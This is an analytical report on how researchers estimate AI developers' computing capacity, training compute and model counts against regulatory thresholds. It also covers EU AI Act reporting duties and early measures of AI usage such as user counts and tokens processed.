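The close agreement for 2025 supports the view that OpenAI meant IT power, since a total of just over 1 million would be at or below the bottom of the spending model's interval. Both models depend on figures that originated with OpenAI, but the power model converts them using watts and the spending model uses prices, so an error in the assumed price wouldn't affect the power model.

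For the end of 2024, the spending model's estimate is 32% higher, possibly because OpenAI was paying more per H100e-hour than Epoch AI assumed. If it had 384,000 H100e and was spending $10.2 billion a year, it paid about $3 per H100e-hour. H100s rented for about that much in 2023, so OpenAI may still have been paying under older, more expensive contracts. Alternatively, most of the growth in spending may have come late in 2025. At $2.30 an hour, 384,000 H100e would have cost $7.7 billion a year, not much above OpenAI's average for 2024.

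Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the model requires neither a price nor a growth curve. The two models' intervals overlap, but the choice between them affects estimates of growth. The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's share of it rose by about half according to the power model but hardly at all according to the spending model.

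Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 allows another rough check. In it, Nvidia says that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e is about 13% of the more than 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share fits the description, but a smaller one could too.

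### Anthropic's capacity

Anthropic has not published its capacity in gigawatts. The main figure for the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI sent investors in April 2026. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI used the memo to argue that it had more capacity than Anthropic and that its lead was widening. OpenAI therefore had a reason to choose a low figure for Anthropic, and the published extracts don't explain how it arrived at 1.4 gigawatts.

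The memo also estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts. The memo may have been out of date, because Anthropic signed or announced several large contracts in April and May, including one for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1.

Epoch AI accounts for the weaker source by giving Anthropic's IT power a wide 90% interval, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The upper bound is 1.9 times the lower bound, compared with 1.6 times for OpenAI's IT power. The upper bound equals OpenAI's own reported capacity. The lower bound largely allows for the possibility that the memo's 1.4 gigawatts meant facility power, which would be about 1.0 gigawatt of IT power if cooling and other loads added 40%.

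Anthropic's chips are also more varied, with Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPUs alongside Nvidia's, so its mix can't be inferred from Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's IT power (90% interval 35 to 70%) and provided 754 H100e per megawatt. It assumes 977 H100e per megawatt for the rest, because TPUs and Nvidia chips are about equally efficient. The weighted average is about 865, and multiplying that by 1,377 MW, the model's median power, gives 1.19 million H100e (90% interval 842,000 to 1.72 million).

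Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only 15%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the memo's power figure.

Amazon's data centres provide a partial check. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi had about 200,000 more, which Anthropic probably used. Together, the two sites could account for over half of the 1.19 million. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above 1 million is plausible. But this evidence can't distinguish 1.1 million from 1.5 million.

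Anthropic's reported cloud bill seems too low for this much compute. It was $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, whereas 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests several explanations:

- Anthropic may have added more of its capacity late in the year, so it had only a few months to pay for it.
- Trainium2s and TPUs are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia chips.
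- Anthropic's chips may provide less compute per megawatt.
- The power and spending figures may cover different things.

Lower efficiency explains little, since Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute is still 68% of its estimate for OpenAI. The timing of the spending probably explains more. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that the prospectus put compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $2.33 billion for the first half, so Anthropic spent more than twice as much in the second half as in the first.

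If both companies' spending grew at steady percentage rates during 2025, Anthropic was spending about $14 billion a year by the end of the year, a little under 60% of OpenAI's roughly $24 billion. The spending and power figures would then be consistent if Anthropic paid only about 15% less per H100e than OpenAI, which is believable given its cheaper chips.

Growth in Anthropic's compute is harder to measure because no power figure exists for 2024, so Epoch AI uses the spending model for that year. It estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Growth from there to 1.19 million H100e would be 5.7-fold, but the two estimates come from different methods. If the power model is right, the spending model's estimate for OpenAI is 32% too high. If its 2024 estimate for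 Anthropic is too high by the same percentage, Anthropic's compute grew about 7.5-fold.

### Compute that developers share with their partners and parent companies

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. It isn't obvious whether the chips that run the models there should count toward the developer's total. They earn money for the developer, but the developer often can't move them to research.

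Epoch AI follows each company's accounting when deciding whether to count the chips that run the company's models on cloud partners' services. Until 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's services and didn't pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips and counts all of the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI includes them. It estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, based on the $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners as their share of revenue.

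The two companies' published totals therefore cover different things. Anthropic's compute is 68% of OpenAI's as published, about 61% if neither total includes chips in partners' services, and perhaps as low as 55% if both do. Contracts can also change which chips it seems reasonable to count. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models, which weakens the case for including the chips in Microsoft's services in OpenAI's total.

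Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs present a different problem because they share chips with the rest of their parent companies. For Google, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e the company owned at the end of 2025 and assumes that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million H100e.

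Google supplied only the split between Cloud and other uses, and didn't say whether it was measuring power, dollars or chips. The two DeepMind shares are largely guesses, with 90% intervals of 20 to 61% and 40 to 81%. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's laboratory used 33 to 81% of the company's running compute and calls the choice "vibe-sy". Meta probably uses most of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements on its social networks.

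Epoch AI's estimate of the share of chips that are running is also approximate, because it applies one typical delay to all of them. If the total number of chips sold triples every year, a third of new chips start running immediately, and the rest wait a year, then 56% of all chips sold are running. A researcher who assumed a one-year delay for every chip would estimate 33%.

### Estimating a data centre's compute from outside

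Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Epoch AI buys sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on cooling units.

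Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a guide to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, Epoch AI normally uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

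Permits can confirm or correct an estimate of a site's power. In the United States, operators normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the applications often list their number and size and sometimes include blueprints. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but many of the largest new sites have less backup capacity than they need to run at full power.

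To estimate compute from a site's power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the site uses. Sometimes the operator discloses this. Otherwise, Epoch AI assumes the site contains the chips its owner was buying about one quarter earlier. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the watts per installed chip, as in the OpenAI model.

Based on the product specifications, actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers corresponds to about 212 MW. Where Epoch AI had other reference values, such as power estimates based on known chip counts, the cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those values.

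Those results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the cooling model to fit the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Even an accurate figure for cooling capacity doesn't determine IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, well under half of the cooling capacity in the example.

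Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

### A worked example: Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a data centre in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Its developer, Crusoe (2025), announced eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of power in total and up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" in each.

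A GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, so Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GB200 NVL72s per building, taken literally, would mean 3.6 million chips and over 7 gigawatts per building. If Crusoe meant GB200 superchips, which contain two Blackwells each, the eight buildings would need about 1.7 gigawatts for IT equipment alone. The only reading that fits within 1.2 gigawatts is 50,000 individual Blackwells per building.

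The calculation for one building is then:

- Compute is 50,000 × 2.53 = about 127,000 H100e.
- IT power is 50,000 × 1,833 watts × 1.14 = about 104 MW.

Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Epoch AI also had six sources for facility power, including permits, the cooling equipment and direct statements. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For eight buildings, that comes to 1.18 GW, close to Crusoe's total.

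The size of each building is therefore fairly certain, but the opening dates are less so. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the following timeline.

| Buildings | Estimated start of operation | Running total (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 127,000 | Crusoe called the first phase "live" four days later, and the building looked finished |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 255,000 | A state filing gave this date for completing the interior |
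| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 509,000 | They looked complete in March, but Oracle said on 22 April that only 200 MW was running |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 764,000 | Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from Building 3 |

Some of the visual evidence is indirect. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw neatly parked cars beside Building 1 and trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2, so it counted only Building 1 as finished. Estimates based on such clues can be wrong. Epoch AI counted Buildings 3 and 4 as running in mid-April 2026, then changed the date to May after Oracle's statement.

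Oracle's statement in September confirmed the power estimate, since 618 MW is exactly six times 103 MW. It was less useful for estimating timing, because Oracle could have delivered Buildings 5 and 6 well before its executives mentioned them. Epoch AI also had to assume that "delivered" meant the chips were installed and ready to use.

In March 2025, Crusoe expected to complete all eight buildings in mid-2026, but Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8 when it reported on the site in September 2026. Those two buildings account for a quarter of the site's estimated compute. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI had Building 3 opening in April, seven months after that September, so it estimated that Building 8 would open in October. Using the later date of 23 May for Building 3, the same reasoning puts Building 8's opening in mid-November.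 Both dates have passed as of early December, but if the fit-out was slower, the site could still have less than 1.02 million H100e running.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site had about 255,000 H100e, or 15% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total compute. Even an exact count at Abilene, OpenAI's best-documented site, would therefore have been a poor guide to the company's total.

### What satellite images miss

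Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to each of the first three buildings, but estimates their compute at 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100e respectively, because it assumes that Google put newer TPUs in the later buildings. If Google moved older chips there instead, the power estimate could be right while the compute estimate for the third building was more than twice the true figure.

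It is also difficult to tell when the chips start running. Amazon's New Carlisle buildings have no external cooling units to count, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates them mainly from their roofs and generators. It estimates that four buildings opened on 23 December 2025, raising the site from 300,000 to 471,000 H100e. If they opened two weeks later, the site's year-end estimate would be too high by 171,000 H100e, more than a third of the total. Amazon said in October that about 500,000 Trainium2s were running, which is consistent with the estimate for the seven earlier buildings but doesn't show when the next four opened.

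Chips don't always run at full power. Epoch AI puts average power use at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site's H100e total is therefore the most computing it could do, and it actually does less.

Permits often show who owns a site, but cloud companies rarely disclose which customer uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. A wrong identification would affect estimates of a single developer's compute more than estimates of the world total.

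Outside researchers would have some trouble repeating these judgements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Two people could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a building with a few parked cars is open.

Many smaller sites are also missing. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. It estimates that these sites contained 46% of the world's running AI compute on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI calculated the 46% by comparing the sites with its estimate of chip sales, so dividing their compute by 0.46 to get a world total would only reproduce that estimate.

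## Estimating training compute and counting large models

A developer's chips limit the size of the models it can train, but don't show how much computing capacity went into any one model. Researchers therefore estimate training compute for each model, then count the models that exceed a regulatory threshold.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method uses the size of the model and of its training data:

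training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, the hardware performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then performs about twice as many operations to work out how each parameter should change, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. This count ignores some operations that depend on how much text the model reads at once, but these are usually a small part of the total for large models.

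The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because DeepSeek published almost all the inputs to both formulas. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first method gives:

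6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also reported that this main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.59 billion chip-seconds, on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections but the same peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the second method also gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

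That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 35% utilisation is an assumption. At 30% the estimate would be 2.8 × 10²⁴, and at 50% it would be 4.7 × 10²⁴. The estimate also depends on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Using that peak with 35% utilisation would double the estimate.

A better way to compare the methods is to calculate the utilisation at which they agree and check whether it is realistic. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. If a researcher had mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters, the first method would have given 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and each chip would have needed to run at about three times its 8-bit peak, which is impossible. The mistake would also have put DeepSeek-V3 well above the European Union's threshold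 of 10²⁵ operations, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold.

The comparison won't reveal compute that is missing from both calculations. After the main stage, DeepSeek used about 124,000 more chip-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and to fine-tune it, which added less than 5%. The later stages can be much larger for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. A researcher who knows only the size of the original training data would miss this later compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, also discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures.

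### When the developer discloses nothing

Many developers publish neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data. Researchers then rely on indirect evidence, and they have to guess a different input for each kind of evidence.

If reporters or the company have revealed the size of the training cluster, the hardware method still works, but the estimator has to assume how long training lasted. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% utilisation would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If training could have lasted 60 to 120 days at 30 to 45% utilisation, the estimate ranges from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶. The developer may also have used part of the cluster for something else.

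Training compute can be estimated from cost instead of the number of chips. A training run that cost $100 million at $2 per H100-hour would have used 50 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the same utilisation. The main danger is misreading what the cost covers. A company's total spending on research compute includes experiments and abandoned runs, so treating all of it as the cost of one model would make the estimate too high.

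How fast a model generates text also gives some indication of its size. The hardware must read the active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a large model is normally slower than a small one on the same chips. But developers can speed up generation in several ways, and outsiders rarely know which chips are running the model. Even a good estimate of the parameter count leaves the number of training tokens unknown.

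The last option is to infer compute from benchmark scores. A researcher fits the relationship between compute and scores for models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate how much compute would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it compared Chinese and non-Chinese models in early 2025. It kept these estimates out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of the others. Including them made no noticeable difference to the comparison, which was about growth rates across many models, but that doesn't show any single estimate was accurate.

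Estimating training compute from benchmark scores becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If a new model is trained with a fifth of the compute of an older model but gets the same score, a relationship fitted to older models will overestimate the new model's compute by a factor of five. The estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects capability, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

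Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how to fill in compute that papers don't state clearly and how Epoch AI records its confidence in each estimate. Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined its confidence grades by 90% intervals. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of roughly 3 of the true value, "Likely" estimates within 10 and "Speculative" estimates within 30. Even the best grade is quite loose, since a "Confident" estimate of 10²⁵ operations covers a range from roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵.

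### The largest models of 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from that point, it would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. Either growth has slowed sharply or Epoch's dataset has no estimate for the largest recent runs.

Growth may have slowed. Earlier estimates put OpenAI's total compute at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If each performed like an H100 at 35% utilisation, OpenAI would have needed all of them for about three months to perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations. It has more chips now, but it also has to serve its users and run experiments. Missing estimates are at least as likely an explanation, since the leading developers rarely disclose the inputs to either formula.

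Without estimates for the largest closed models, the highest estimate in the series would stay at Grok 4's level however much compute developers used, and the trend would seem to flatten. The remaining data points would increasingly come from developers that publish their parameter counts and training data, many of which have less compute. Researchers can fill the gap by inferring compute from benchmark scores, but then the newest and most important points are also the most speculative. A safer approach is to publish the trend only up to the last date with good coverage and show later models as ranges.

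### Counting models above a threshold

To count models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, a researcher first has to decide what qualifies as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs that exceed the threshold. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Counting every released variant would give a higher number.

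The researcher also has to decide which models to count. Epoch AI includes only "notable" models, which are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. This restriction changes the count little near the frontier but a lot well below it. As of May 2025, at least 324 models had likely been trained with more than 10²³ operations, and only 156 of them were notable.

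Some notable models also have no compute estimate. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute values for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it knew of. It expected the gap to matter less over time because the number of models with known compute had grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable base models. If both trends continued, 140 of 155 models would have known compute in 2030. That now looks optimistic for the largest models, given how little their developers disclose. Epoch AI may also not have recorded the newest models yet.

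Errors in the individual estimates usually inflate the count, because small models are more common than large ones and a threshold therefore tends to have more models just below it than just above it. Suppose that 10 models used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 40 used 5 × 10²⁴, so the correct count above 10²⁵ is 10. If each estimate has a 90% interval extending a factor of 3 in both directions, and the errors are log-normal, every model has about a 15% chance of being placed on the wrong side of the threshold. On average, 6 of the 40 smaller models move up and 1.5 of the 10 larger ones move down, which gives a count of 14.5. If the intervals extend a factor of 10 instead, the average count is about 19, almost twice the true number.

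One remedy is to give each model a probability of being above the threshold and add up the probabilities. This avoids treating a model estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ as certainly above the threshold and one estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ as certainly below it. The probabilities need to account for smaller models being more common, or the total will be too high.

An error that affects every model in the same direction can be just as serious. In Epoch AI's median projection, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, while the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold. If a researcher overestimated every model's compute by a factor of two, their count would run roughly five or six months ahead, and at the start of 2026 they would count about 16 models instead of 10.

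### The 2025 forecasts

Epoch AI made its projection in three steps. It first used investment, hardware price-performance and training length to project the compute of each year's largest training run. It then spread the other models below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with many small models and a few near the frontier. Finally, it projected the number of notable models per year and drew that many from the distribution.

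Its three scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier. The table shows how many models exceed 10²⁶ operations in each scenario.

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 | Largest training cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

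The scenarios partly reflect staff judgement. Epoch AI asked 13 of its employees for forecasts and, for two of the inputs, chose paths that roughly matched the average forecast. It also reduced the investment figures after finding that the median and aggressive scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

Another 2025 forecast gave a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations released by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% interval: 45 to 148). Epoch AI's median forecast implies roughly 120 models above 10²⁶ at that date, if the count grows at a steady percentage rate between 2027 and 2030. That is within the other forecast's interval, but the two used similar historical trends, so their agreement is weak evidence that those trends will continue.

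The 2028 forecast can't be checked for another two years, but Epoch AI's projection for the start of 2027 can be checked soon. The first model in its dataset trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. To match the median projection, developers would have had to release about 20 more notable models above that level during 2026. They had enough compute to do so. With a tenth of the compute it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days.

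It is hard to tell from public data whether they did. A dataset that listed only 12 such models in January 2027 would fit the conservative scenario, but it would also fit the median scenario if developers hadn't disclosed enough about the other 18 to classify them. Researchers could learn more by listing every major release of 2026 and recording whether each was probably above 10²⁶, probably below or impossible to classify. The size of the last group would show how much the forecast's apparent success or failure depends on missing data.

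If the forecasts are roughly right, a fixed threshold will soon cover far more models than it did when legislators chose it. A regulator could raise the threshold or define it relative to the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. But to apply a relative threshold, outsiders would need to know the size of the largest run, which is the figure they are most likely to lack.

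### What developers must report in the European Union

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the developer knows that it will.

A developer may have to notify the Commission before training is finished. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate compute before starting a large run, since they have to allocate the chips in advance. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the developer should keep monitoring actual and expected compute use. The notification should state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how the developer calculated it.

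Developers may use either the hardware method or the parameter method. Under the guidelines, their estimate should be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵, the true value would be between about 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵. This margin is much stricter than the factor of 3 for Epoch AI's best grade, but developers have records of their own chips and training time.

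With a 30% margin of error, it can still be unclear whether a model exceeds the threshold. If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could place a model on the wrong side.

The legal total can also be larger than an outsider's estimate because it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Compute for evaluations and failed experiments doesn't count. An outsider who estimates compute from the parameter count and the original training tokens might put a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the developer has to report more than 10²⁵.

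The EU's definition of a model is closer to Epoch AI's. The European Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the original model. The Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Very little of this information becomes public. Developers must document the computing resources and energy they used, but they give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but it doesn't include the compute figure. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of these summaries and, by its assessment, about 20 more models that should have had one. Several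 summaries were hard to find, and some didn't make clear which models they covered, so they don't provide a reliable list of large models either.

The law, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the list as of early December 2026. Even without compute figures, the list would give researchers a useful but inexact check on a count of models above the threshold. Any model notified on the basis of compute would be above 10²⁵ by the developer's own estimate. However, the Commission can also designate models for other reasons, and a developer can persuade it that a model above the threshold doesn't carry systemic risk.

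The Commission has had stronger means of getting the underlying figures since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and the Commission didn't name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training content.

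Even the Commission's records may be incomplete for now. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a model used only for a company's own research may never reach that market. Erben and colleagues also discuss the challenge of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

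## Early measures of AI deployment

Chip counts and training compute show what AI companies can run, but not how much people use AI. Evidence about use comes from company announcements, surveys of firms, payment records and samples of traffic. Much of it appears within weeks, sooner than most evidence about compute, but each source measures something different.

### Company-stated users

OpenAI usually reports how many people use ChatGPT each week. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists its announcements of 800 million for October 2025 and 1.2 billion for September–October 2026, an increase of 50% in about a year. The latest statement, from 2 December 2026, was still "over 1.2 billion".

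OpenAI announced 900 million weekly active users for ChatGPT in February 2026 and 1 billion in late August. In July, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cited a report that ChatGPT was reaching 1 billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected. OpenAI therefore went six months without announcing a new milestone while growth was behind its own plan.

Companies tend to announce a user count when it passes a round number or when they have a product to promote. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI announced 1 billion weekly users alongside an upgrade to its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion on 2 November at its own event in New York, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Growth calculated between two announcements can be roughly right over a year, but it is unreliable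 over a month or two. ChatGPT appears to have added 200 million users soon after August and only 100 million in the six months before. Part of that jump may be real, because OpenAI also removed message limits for free accounts in August, but the earlier count was given only as "more than 1 billion", so the increase may have been smaller than 200 million.

The definition of a user can also change between announcements. OpenAI passed "1 billion" three times in 2026:

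- In May, ChatGPT's app reached 1 billion monthly users.
- On 31 July, OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable, that total included people who used OpenAI's models through other companies' products.
- In August, ChatGPT itself reached 1 billion weekly users.

Google and Meta count monthly users, and each has claimed about 1 billion for its assistant. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly count. A monthly count includes people who used a product only once that month, so it is at least as high as the weekly count for the same product. Adding the companies' totals would also double-count anyone who uses two assistants.

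The number of paying users has the same problem. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026 and more than 100 million paying users in December, but only the December figure includes business accounts. Including the more than 9 million business accounts OpenAI had in February, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or about 70% rather than 100%.

### Tokens processed

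A user count treats someone who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Token counts reflect that difference, but companies publish them for different periods and products. In 2025:

- Google said it processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May, 980 trillion in July and 1,300 trillion in October, across all its products.
- Microsoft said it processed 100 trillion in the first quarter, half of them in March, through its Foundry service for developers.
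- OpenAI said in October that it processed 6 billion a minute for developers, or about 260 trillion a month. This left out ChatGPT.
- China's National Data Administration put the whole country's use at more than 30 trillion a day at the end of June, or about 900 trillion a month.

Google's October token total is five times OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence of which company's models people used more, because only Google's total includes its consumer products. Google could also raise its total by showing AI answers on more searches, without anyone choosing to use AI more. A developer's own staff and agents use tokens too, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a published total includes those tokens.

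Before answering, reasoning models write out intermediate steps that users never see, so a question that once needed 500 tokens might need 5,000. If a company switches its users to such a model, its token total can rise tenfold even if users ask no more questions. This may partly explain why Google's total doubled between May and July 2025.

Cached tokens cause a larger distortion for agents. An agent calls a model many times during a task and sends much of the same text each time. The provider can store and reuse its earlier processing of that text, which takes far less computation than processing it again. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, use about five times as many tokens as people, and that about 85% of the usage involves cached input. It lists OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6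 Sol as $4.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones.

At those prices, agents' input costs an average of:

0.15 × $4.00 + 0.85 × $0.40 = $0.94 per million tokens

Agents use five times as many tokens as people, but their use costs only about 18% more if none of people's input is cached. In other reports of the same data, agents' cached share is nearer 70%, which would make the difference 85%. Neither calculation includes the tokens that models write, which cost more than input tokens.

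Caching also affects comparisons between companies. Ramp Economics Lab, the research arm of the payments company Ramp, found that the share of tokens that were cached was less than half as large for Google as for its competitors. A million Google tokens in that data therefore probably involve more new processing than a million tokens from a competitor.

Token use and spending can diverge quickly. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. In the four weeks to 23 October, the businesses whose token use Ramp tracks used 37% more tokens but spent 9% more. An estimate of revenue growth based only on token counts would have been about four times too high.

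### Run rates

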